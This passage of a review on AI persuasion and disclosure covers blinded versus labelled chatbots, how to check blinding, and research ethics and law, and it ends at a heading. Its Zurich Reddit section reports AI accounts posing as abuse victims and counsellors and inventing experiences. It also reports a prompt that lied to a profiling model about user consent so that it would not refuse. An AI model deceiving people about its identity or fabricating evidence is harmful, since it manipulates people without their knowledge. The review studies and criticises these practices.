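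### Two experiments on conspiracy beliefs

Two experiments with similar designs produced conflicting results on whether the label matters. In both, people described a belief they held and a language model tried to talk them out of it.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and the rest that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other poorly supported beliefs, with no significant difference between the two labels. The "expert" label was fairly weak. Only 45% of the people who got it later wrote something that clearly showed they thought the expert was human, and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

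Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that a model reduced confidence in COVID-19 conspiracy theories less when it was labelled as an AI. Confidence in these theories fell by 7.1 points when they called the model an AI and by 12.9 when they called it a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, a gap of 5.9 points (95% interval 2.6 to 9.2). They had expected the AI label to help, because people might find a machine more neutral.

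The gap is probably too large, however, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that their partner was human, which left 182. If those 87 changed their minds only as much as the AI-label group did, including them would reduce the gap to 4.0 points. If they didn't change their minds at all, it would be 1.7 points. The figure that includes the doubters is more useful to a company deciding whether to hide its AI, since some of its users will also doubt that they are talking to a human.

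Ballot and colleagues suggest that the results may disagree because people care more about the source when the subject is their health, or because the public has become warier of AI. Neither experiment tested these explanations. A third possible explanation is that the deception was more convincing, since it included backstories, delays and spelling mistakes.

### Trials that reveal nothing about the partner

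Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, paired 900 people with either GPT-4 or another person for a live ten-minute debate on a question such as whether students should wear uniforms. They asked participants to persuade their opponents but did not ask them to work out whether they faced GPT-4 or a person. Some opponents received the participant's age, politics and other personal details.

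With personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with an ordinary human opponent. Without it, the increase was 22%, which could easily be chance. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that the personalised version also beat the plain one, but that difference is not statistically significant (*P* = 0.07), according to their *Author Correction* (2026). The study therefore doesn't establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive.

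People who thought their opponent had been an AI had 37% higher odds of greater agreement with its side after the debate (95% interval 3% to 83%). This belief may not have caused the shift, because the researchers did not assign beliefs at random and asked about them only at the end. People may yield more easily to a machine because losing to one is less embarrassing, or they may have found the arguments impressive and concluded that an AI must have written them.

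A raw comparison would also be confounded by the opponent's real identity. About three quarters of those who debated GPT-4 identified it, while those who debated a person did no better than chance. At these rates, about half of the people who thought they had faced an AI had actually faced one, compared with a quarter of those who thought they had faced a person. Better arguments from GPT-4 could therefore produce the link even if beliefs had no effect. Salvi and colleagues say that the link is only a correlation. Ballot and colleagues, who assigned the label at random, found an effect in the other direction.

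#### Debaters and canvassers

The largest trials of this kind are in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included debating champions and professional canvassers, who competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In a separate test, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

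Hackenburg and colleagues neither told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI nor asked them to guess, because most took part several times and the question could have affected later conversations. Many participants probably recognized the AI anyway, because it replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The results therefore don't isolate the quality of the words, because they may already include any penalty that people attach to an AI.

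In one condition, the AI had to write at human length and speed. Participants rated it as more human-like, but it persuaded them less, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Seeming more human evidently did not make up for the drop in checkable claims, from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had already found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that models persuaded more when their instructions led them to make more claims.

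Some of those claims were inaccurate. In the 2026 trials, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate.

### Comfort

Early research on emotional support separated the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of knowing its source. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but that people felt less heard when they learned a reply came from an AI. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* calls these "two dueling effects". An openly labelled AI could therefore seem no better than a person even if its replies were much better.

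*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience and received an AI-written reply labelled as coming from a human or an AI. They found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. They felt less of this benefit if they suspected, unprompted, that the person had used AI.

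In the first of these studies, people rated responses labelled as human 0.34 standard deviations higher on empathy than responses labelled as AI. A randomly chosen person who saw the human label would give a higher rating than one who saw the AI label about 60% of the time. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with a different model and found a difference of 0.47. The replication was a class project with 272 people in the final analysis, so the larger figure is less precise.

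A well-written reply can outweigh the penalty for being labelled as AI. In Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, 556 people compared replies to other people's experiences. They rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones, even when they knew who had written each. But the raters were not the people who needed comfort, and a reply can seem kind to an onlooker without helping the recipient.

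The AI label can also help. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, had people imagine or discuss minor slights, such as a rude remark. When participants believed support came from an AI, they worried less about being judged and reported better well-being. This is compatible with Rubin and colleagues' findings, since people may feel a machine cares less and still prefer it for an embarrassing problem. Raveendhran and Foulk measured well-being immediately afterwards, so how long the benefit lasts is unknown.

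A label may affect people who don't believe it. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people confided more in a chatbot introduced as human and felt more comforted by it, although most suspected it was a chatbot. If that holds up, researchers can't tell whether a label affected people just by checking whether they believed it.

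### Sales and medical advice

The best-known field experiment on disclosure found a much larger effect than any of these. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not reveal what it was, it sold as well as proficient workers and about four times as well as inexperienced ones. Revealing it at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80%, which would put the chatbot roughly level with the inexperienced workers. Revealing it later in the call reduced purchases by less.

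Two differences between the studies help explain why this effect is so large when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found none. Customers who answered the phone in 2019 presumably assumed the caller was human, so disclosure changed their belief almost completely. They could also hang up, whereas the British participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages before continuing a paid survey.

Online shoppers often know that the assistant is a chatbot, so it would be more useful to tell them what it has been instructed to do. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot promoted certain products to shoppers. One group was warned about this and saw a "Sponsored" label beside the products. When the researchers later explained the manipulation in full, the share of this group choosing promoted products fell by 5 percentage points, about the same drop as in groups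 that had seen no label. The warning had apparently given shoppers little information they could use. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice may have worked better because it quoted the chatbot's instructions.

Google used blinding to compare medical consultations by its AI system AMIE with those by primary care doctors. Actors playing patients consulted either AMIE or a doctor by text, without being told which. The actors and a group of specialists, who also weren't told, rated AMIE higher on most measures. This is good evidence about the quality of AMIE's side of the conversation, but weaker evidence about how patients would receive it, because an actor isn't ill and has less reason to care whether a doctor is there.

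In the experiment reported in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice as less empathic (by 0.27 standard deviations) and less reliable (by 0.28) when it was labelled as coming from an AI instead of a human. They found it equally easy to understand. Advice labelled as coming from a human working with an AI was rated no better than advice labelled as coming from an AI alone, so patients might rate a doctor who discloses using AI as low as an AI alone.

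### Forecasting the effect of an AI that must identify itself

The label effects are easier to compare in standard deviations:

| Study | Outcome | Labels compared | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy opinion after a message | AI v human | −0.06, could be chance |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Policy opinion after a chat | AI v none | About 0 |
| Boissin and colleagues | Giving up an unfounded belief | AI v "expert" | No clear difference |
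| Ballot and colleagues | Giving up a COVID-19 conspiracy belief | AI v human | −0.30 |
| Rubin and colleagues | Empathy felt in a reply (first study) | AI v human | −0.34 |
| *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* | Reliability of advice | AI v human | −0.28 |

(The first figure uses a standard deviation of about 16 points, which follows from the published standard error.)

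The label barely affected people's opinions of policies, but it did affect how cared for they felt. One explanation is that a fact about drug imports is equally useful whoever supplies it, whereas people value sympathy partly because somebody felt it. The COVID-19 result doesn't fit this explanation neatly, but those participants were deciding whether to trust someone who told them they were wrong about their health.

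We can't safely forecast how an AI will do under a disclosure rule by subtracting a standard penalty from its result in a blinded trial. A campaign might want to know whether a labelled chatbot would still beat canvassers by the 5.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026. The advantage would fall to 4.9 points using the penalty that Gallegos and colleagues found, and to zero using the one that Ballot and colleagues found. If most participants had already recognised the AI, neither subtraction would be right, and the advantage might stay at 5.9 points.

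How much a label reduces an AI's effectiveness depends on what people would believe without it. Disclosure makes little difference for a text chatbot that instantly sends long replies, because people probably suspect it is an AI already, but it could make an AI that passes for a human on the telephone much less effective.

Disclosure can also affect whether people agree to talk at all. People whom an AI would persuade or comfort may not want to talk to one. The title of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes this problem. Suppose a chatbot shifts the opinions of people who talk to it by 13 points with or without a label, but the label reduces the share who agree to talk from 20% to 10%. The label then halves the average shift among everyone contacted, from 2.6 points to 1.3, even though a trial among people who had already agreed to talk would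 find no disclosure effect.

Even a correct forecast of the immediate effect may be a poor guide to the effect over the following year. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. A company or campaign that wants a realistic estimate would have to randomise the label before people decide whether to talk, count everyone it contacted, and ask them again months later.

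## Checking whether people stayed unaware

Blinding can fail even if the testers tell participants nothing. People may recognise the AI from its play, read about it on a forum or guess. Medical researchers have the same problem, but according to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, most randomised trials never measure how well their blinding worked.

### Asking for a guess

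The simplest check is to ask people after the encounter whether they faced an AI or a human, let them answer "don't know", and ask how sure they are. Someone who is 55% sure and someone who is certain may both answer "AI", but they probably played differently. Asking for the probability that they faced an AI covers both questions and gives an estimate of *b*, but only of what people believe after the game.

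Testers should ask people whether they suspected an AI last, because the question can plant the suspicion. They can start with open questions, such as what people thought the study was about and whether anything about the other player seemed odd. An unprompted mention of AI is better evidence of unblinding than picking "AI" from a list.

The wording of the question greatly affects the answers. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, people chatted for a week with a human and an AI, believing that both were human. They had only brief doubts during the week, but 20 of 22 correctly named the AI once the researchers told them that one partner was an AI. By then they only had to choose between two partners and could reread a week of messages with that knowledge, so their answers don't show that they had been suspicious all along.

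Asking people whether they thought their partner was an AI also spoils later rounds if the same people take part again, because they will start looking for an AI. For this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues instead had people rate how human-like their partner was, as one of seven ratings. This is less likely to raise suspicion, but the ratings can't be converted into the share of people who thought they were talking to an AI. Researchers could also ask a small random group after each round and leave that group out of later rounds.

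### Forums and patterns of play

In a trial lasting weeks, testers also need to monitor the places where players talk, because one person who shares a replay can unblind many others, as happened when players exposed AlphaStar's accounts. Testers can decide in advance to report separately any games played after the first public mention of the AI, so that they don't choose the cut-off after seeing the results.

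Software can check whether an AI's play would reveal that it is an AI. *Identification of Play Styles in Universal Fighting Engine* (Yuda, Kamei and colleagues, 2021) measured how often fighting-game players used each sequence of three actions. By this measure, three of the four human players were more similar to the other humans than to the game's built-in AI. Fourteen viewers of match clips did much worse than the software, with 37% of their answers right, 41% wrong and 22% "not sure".

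Participants may fail to identify an AI even when its behaviour follows a recognisable pattern. In the undisclosed-teammate experiment by Yan and colleagues, software picked out the AI in 95% of groups with two humans and one AI, but the participants did no better than chance. They tended to suspect teammates who replied quickly, but the AIs were not reliably faster. They also took a conversational style as a sign of a human, although it was a strong sign of an AI.

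Testers can also look for changes in how people play, such as slower reactions or strange probing moves against the AI. These changes are weak evidence that people noticed the AI, because they may be responses to how it plays. Yuda and colleagues found that people kept much the same style against most opponents but changed it more against very weak or very strong AIs. Unchanged reaction times don't show that people stayed unaware, either. In Ferraz and Houf's auction, the "optimal" label changed people's bids but not how quickly they responded.

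### Bang's blinding index

Medical researchers often summarise people's guesses with Bang's blinding index, which dates from 2004:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{correct guesses} - \text{incorrect guesses}}{\text{all respondents, including "don't know"}}.$$

The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses incorrectly, and 0 if correct and incorrect guesses balance. If 100 people met the AI and 40 said "AI", 25 said "human" and 35 said they didn't know, the index would be (40 − 25)/100 = 0.15.

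Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, give two rules of thumb for good blinding. The strict one requires an index between -0.2 and 0.2, and the looser one allows anything between -0.3 and 0.3. The example passes both, but with only 100 people its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.31, so the blinding could have been perfect or fairly poor.

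The index would also be 0.15 if 15 people said "AI" and the other 85 didn't know. Fifteen correct guesses and no incorrect ones would suggest that something had revealed the AI to a minority. Testers should publish the three counts as well as the index.

#### People who met a human

The 40 correct guesses in the example mean little until the testers put the same question to people who met a human. The table shows two possible results:

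| | Say "AI" | Say "human" | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met the AI | 40 | 25 | 35 | 0.15 |
| Met a human, first possibility | 40 | 25 | 35 | −0.15 |
| Met a human, second possibility | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0.45 |

In the first case, people suspect an AI equally often whether they meet an AI or a human, so they can't tell the difference, and the two indices add up to 0. In the second, the indices add up to 0.60, and many people can tell.

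Results from only one group can be misleading. In an acupuncture trial described by Muñoz Laguna and colleagues, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that it was real, but so did 19 of the 21 who received a sham treatment. Taken alone, the first group's index of 1 would look like complete unblinding.

The data from Yan and colleagues show the same pattern with AI:

| | Judged AI | Judged human | Not sure | Index |
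|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI teammates | 217 | 358 | 110 | −0.21 |
| Human teammates | 245 | 495 | 147 | 0.28 |

Both indices fall outside the strict limit, but only because people usually guessed "human" for everyone. Their sum is 0.08, which could easily be due to chance.

In a large trial, even a small index can reflect some ability to tell AI from human. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, cardiologists guessed whether an AI or a sonographer had made each of 3,495 initial assessments of heart scans. The index was about 0.08 in each group, well within the limits. But the two indices summed to 0.16 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.19), so the cardiologists did slightly better than chance. Radiologists came closer to guessing in *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, with indices of 0.007 and −0.031.

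A sum near zero suggests that suspicion didn't bias the comparison between the AI and the humans, but people may still have been suspicious. If 40% of people suspect their opponent is an AI, whether or not it is, the AI's own score partly reflects how it performs against suspicious opponents.

#### When people suspect a human

In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, the researchers told everyone at the start, including people assigned to human-only discussions, that AI agents might take part. That notice probably explains some of the false suspicion in the human-only discussions.

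False suspicion can change how an encounter goes. *Are you an AI?* examined 1,157 crisis-line conversations in which clients suspected that their counsellor was using AI. When counsellors offered reassurance, 55% of clients became less suspicious and another 28% moved on. When counsellors changed the subject, 52% pressed the point, expressed frustration or ended the conversation. The counsellors chose how to respond, so the difference may not be due to the reassurance.

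### The trap of sorting people by their guesses

Testers can get a false result if they drop everyone who identified the AI, or compare those people with the rest, because what happens in the encounter affects people's guesses.

Suppose a hidden AI wins 60 of 100 games and people's suspicions have no effect on how they play. Afterwards, half of the 60 losers say it was an AI, perhaps because it seemed too good, but only 8 of the 40 winners do:

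| Person's guess | Games | AI's wins | AI's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 38 | 30 | 79% |
| Human or don't know | 62 | 30 | 48% |
| Everyone | 100 | 60 | 60% |

Dropping the people who guessed correctly would lower the AI's win rate from 60% to 48%. Comparing them with everyone else would suggest that recognising the AI made people 31 percentage points more likely to lose. Both the lower win rate and the apparent effect would be wrong, because losing led people to guess that their opponent was an AI.

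Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start of a study, but selecting people by something that happens later can make the groups differ again. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to conditions including a labelled chatbot and a chatbot posing as a human. In the second condition, the researchers analysed only the people who believed the chatbot was human. If people who had a poor conversation were more likely to realise they were talking to a chatbot, excluding them would make the disguised chatbot look better than it was.

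The safest main analysis keeps everyone in their randomly assigned condition, whatever they guessed. It estimates what happens when testers hide an AI from people like these, some of whom will realise it is an AI, which is often what a company or regulator wants to know. Testers can still report results for people who stayed unaware, as long as they don't present them as a randomised comparison.

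#### Randomising the chance of meeting an AI

Testers can measure the effect of belief itself by randomising something that changes it. For example, they could tell one group that the chance of meeting an AI is 10% and another that it is 90%, then choose opponents at those rates so that both statements are true. Among people who meet the AI, the two groups should differ only in what the testers told them.

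Let *V* be the AI's score in each group and *b̄* the average belief that the opponent is an AI. Then

$$\text{effect of belief} = \frac{V_{90} - V_{10}}{\bar{b}_{90} - \bar{b}_{10}}.$$

Suppose the AI wins 60% of games in the 10% group and 50% in the 90% group, while average belief rises from 0.2 to 0.7. Going from certain that the opponent is human to certain that it is an AI would then lower the AI's win rate by 10/0.5 = 20 percentage points. This assumes that the statement affects play only through *b* and that the effect is proportional to the change in belief.

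Everyone in this design knows that they might meet an AI, so the testers can ask for *b* before play starts, when the result can't influence the answer. The drawback is that the 10% group needs about 1,000 people for 100 of them to meet the AI. The design also can't show what happens when people have no idea that an AI might be present.

### People who don't believe the label

Disclosure can also fail, because people may doubt both true and false labels. Ferraz and Houf truthfully told some people that their opponent was human, and most of these people later guessed that it had been an AI.

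Testers therefore need to ask both what the label said and whether people believed it. Godazgar and colleagues asked both questions in their bargaining experiment and found that 9% of participants doubted that the supposed AIs were real. That figure is probably too low, because about 540 participants had seen only opponents labelled Human and so had no AI label to doubt. If none of them reported doubts, the rate among the others was about 12%. The question also didn't cover doubts about opponents labelled Human.

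Excluding people who disbelieve a label has the same problem as excluding those who guess correctly, because a partner's behaviour can cause the disbelief. A better remedy is to test the label's wording on a separate group beforehand and change it if many people don't believe it.

### Supposed humans who use AI

A "human" label may also be less accurate than the researchers think, because participants in online studies can use AI themselves. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* distinguishes people who hand a whole study to an AI agent from people who use AI for part of it. A participant who suspects that a partner labeled human is an AI could therefore be partly right.

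Estimates of how common this is range from 1% to more than 80%, partly because they count different things on different platforms. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory saw clear signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, treat that figure as an upper bound because it relies on detecting copying and pasting, which people may do for other reasons. In their own surveys of 250 people in mid-2025, suspected AI use ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

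Fully automated participants seem much rarer on most platforms. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents and detected agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk but no more than 1% elsewhere. Most of the detected agents looked like old-fashioned bots. Prolific, one of the platforms in the study, funded it and built the detector. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the results because Prolific hasn't shared the detector.

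*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of online participants failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed online may have been careless humans, who are probably more common there than in a supervised room.

The best evidence on partial use is *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, in which Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 submissions. This let them observe AI use without relying on a detector or on workers' honesty. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 5% of workers accounted for 64% of those. The true rate could be higher, because the histories covered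 only ChatGPT, and because workers who used it heavily for studies may have been less willing to share theirs.

That average may not apply to studies of live conversation. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment, detection software flagged the chat messages of 79 of 1,500 participants, or about 5%. When the researchers excluded those people, the longer notice still reduced persuasion by about 7 points. Excluding them is a useful check, but participants wrote the messages after random assignment, so the analysis that includes everyone should remain the main one.

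If a share *q* of the human partners pass on an AI's replies, the measured difference between AI and human partners shrinks to about (1 − *q*) times its true size. If 10% did this, a 5-point difference would become 4.5 points. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation with the same proportional loss, in which 10% AI assistance reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. They also cite a simulation in which a smaller share of assistance inflated the result instead of shrinking it.

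No single check catches every AI agent. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of agent through a survey. One hidden instruction caught the five agents that used a free, open-source browser tool on every run, but it never caught the four commercial agents. Written answers separated agents from people better than timing did, but these agents were from early 2026, and newer ones may write more like people.

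Researchers can also record typing and pasting, with participants' consent. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among 50 Prolific workers whom they had asked not to use it, but a request is weak protection when workers face no penalty for ignoring it. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 submissions in which workers had used ChatGPT despite an explicit ban and a researcher had then decided whether to pay. In all 60 cases, the researcher chose to pay. When a few people supply many of the human conversations, as Hackenburg and colleagues' debaters and canvassers did, it may be practical to have them work in a supervised room.

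## Consent, deception and disclosure rules

A blinded test works only if some people don't know whether they are interacting with an AI, which they might have wanted to know. Whether testers may withhold this depends on research ethics, the law, and the rules of the site where the test takes place.

Much depends on how testers keep people unaware. Withholding means saying nothing about who the opponent is, as Meta did in Cicero's league games. Agreed withholding means people consent in advance to not being told something, as AlphaStar's opponents did when they opted in. Lying means telling people something false, as Godazgar and colleagues did when they labelled human bargainers "AI".

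Withholding an AI's identity may turn into lying if the AI can talk, a problem that doesn't arise with a Go program. The AI goes beyond withholding if it denies being a bot when a player asks, or mentions a day job it doesn't have. Testers who plan only to withhold therefore have to decide in advance how the AI will answer when asked whether it is a bot.

### What research ethics allows

In the United States, a federal regulation called the Common Rule governs research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities apply it more widely. It normally requires informed consent, but an ethics board can let researchers leave out some or all of the usual information if the study poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead otherwise, and will not harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers must also give people the missing information afterwards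 where appropriate. Minimal risk means risk no greater than that of daily life, which almost certainly includes the risk of losing an online game to a stranger.

The rules are more lenient when participants agree in advance to have information withheld. The Common Rule exempts some brief, harmless experiments, such as having people play an online game, from most of its requirements. If the researchers deceive participants about the nature or purpose of the study, the exemption applies only if participants agreed beforehand that they would be unaware or misled. A consent form saying "some of your opponents may be AI, and we won't tell you which" would probably be enough. However, the exemption covers only adults, and public game ladders include many teenagers whose ages the testers can't check.

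The American Psychological Association's ethics code, which binds its members, is stricter about justification. Psychologists may deceive participants only if the study has significant value and no effective alternative that avoids deception is feasible. They may not deceive participants about anything likely to cause severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

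Experimental economists mostly refuse to lie to participants, and the journal *Experimental Economics* doesn't publish studies that use deception. The main reason is that participants who have been lied to may doubt the instructions in later studies, including those run by other researchers. Most economists do accept withholding information, so they can leave an AI undisclosed but can't call it human. Ferraz and Houf's auction met this standard because every statement in it was true.

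Researchers can combine disclosure, advance warning and debriefing. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports studies in which a chatbot sometimes argued for false theories. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, so they agreed to the risk of being misled without learning which claims to distrust. Everyone who had heard the false case received a correction before leaving.

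None of these codes automatically binds a games company or a hobbyist. A company that uses its own money to test an agent on strangers may have no ethics board to review the test.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-known dispute over an undisclosed AI test involves r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta".

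From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written replies on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without disclosing that AI had written them. Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), argues that earlier persuasion studies relied on paid participants who knew researchers were watching, so nobody could tell whether the results would hold in ordinary life.

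The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the "generic" condition, language models received only the post. In the "personalised" condition, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the "community" condition, the replies came from a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 drafts for each post, a model picked the best, and the account usually posted it after about 15 minutes. A researcher checked every reply for harmful content.

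| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval | Rank among expert users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% | 98th percentile |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% | 96th percentile |
| Community style | 9% | 5–14% | 75th percentile |
| Ordinary human replies | 3% | 2–3% | – |

The researchers left out posts that were later deleted, so these rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts that the accounts answered. The missing data can't explain the whole result. If the three groups were about equal in size, roughly 70 of the 478 replies earned a delta. Even if none of the replies to deleted posts had earned one, the rate across all 1,061 posts would have been 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate.

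The figures are hard to interpret. A delta is a public courtesy and may not reflect a lasting change of mind. The system skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, but the human replies may have included answers to those posts. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* adds that the researchers had no controls for other bots or trolls on the forum. None of the AI replies were labeled, so the experiment can't show how much hiding the AI mattered.

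The personalised replies beat the generic ones by 1.2 percentage points, about 0.3 standard errors, so there is no sign that profiling people from their old posts made the AI more persuasive. This profiling was among the most criticised parts of the study.

#### Invented people

The researchers told the forum's moderators that they "did not disclose" the AI, a phrase that leaves out the false identities the accounts claimed. According to the moderators' announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

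*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examined 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. In 43% of them, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own, and in 65% it appealed to personal experience as a source of authority. Ordinary users can invent a past too, but most presumably don't. The comparison with human replies therefore measures the combined effect of the AI's arguments and its freedom to make up evidence.

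The researchers also misled their profiling model. Its prompt, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely claimed that the users had "provided informed consent", presumably to stop the model from refusing.

#### What the ethics committee had said

The draft says that the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the university says the committee had reservations. A spokeswoman told Ho (2025) that the committee had reviewed a project of four studies on reducing political polarisation, one of which involved chatbots in online forums. The university told 404 Media that the committee considered this study "exceptionally challenging". The committee gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

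The researchers broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI and told participants nothing until the study was over. The moderators also say that the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again, which would mean the committee never assessed the profiling.

#### The reaction

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university and told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. They said they would have refused permission if asked, and called the forum "a decidedly human space". One of them told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

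Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the remaining accounts and said it would send the university and the researchers formal legal demands. Swissinfo reported that a data protection official was also concerned about the profiling, but first had to establish whether to investigate the university or the individual researchers.

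The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but initially defended publication, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the paper would be out of proportion to its insights. Within days, after the public reaction, it announced that the researchers had decided not to publish. It also promised stricter reviews and said its committee would coordinate with online communities before such experiments.

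The researchers closed public access to the draft, but Retraction Watch had saved a copy, and another study has already used the released comments. Not publishing may still discourage imitators, as the moderators hoped, because the researchers got no journal article from their work.

### The law in December 2026

#### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has the broadest disclosure rule. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. A university can be a provider, because the term covers anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, people must be told clearly and from the start of the first interaction.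 Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

This duty began on 2 August 2026, as planned. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect a few days earlier, but some reports of a "delay" are about other duties. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the package postponed many rules for high-risk AI to December 2027. Within Article 50, it gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, a deadline that has now passed, to add machine-readable marks to the content those systems generate. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the extra time never applied to telling people they are interacting with an AI.

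The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) endorsed guidelines on Article 50 in July, but they were to apply only after formal adoption in every language. The Commission has since published the translations, and its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) lists the guidelines as adopted. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the law, but a court could interpret it differently.

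Providers don't have to tell people they are dealing with an AI if that is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. This exception doesn't cover a blinded test, which is designed so that the AI isn't obvious. The Act also exempts some systems authorised by law to detect or investigate crime.

#### Does Article 50 cover a game account?

The Commission's guidelines apply the duty to systems designed for "a genuine two-way exchange" in which the AI deals with a person directly. Cicero's messages would clearly count. A StarCraft agent that only moves units is a harder case, though it responds to everything its opponent does. Chambers' *Same NPC, different rules*, a legal commentary on computer-controlled game characters, notes that people in a multiplayer game might mistake such a character for another player, so its presence may not be obvious. An agent that deliberately plays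 under a human-looking name is at least as easy to mistake for a human.

The rule may not cover a system that acts through a human intermediary. In the Hearthstone trial, a person pressed the key for each action the AI chose. If the Commission counts this person as an intermediary, the AI would not have interacted directly with its opponents. That would be odd, because the person decided nothing and the opponents were as unaware of the AI as they would have been if it had pressed the keys itself.

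#### Does it cover a study?

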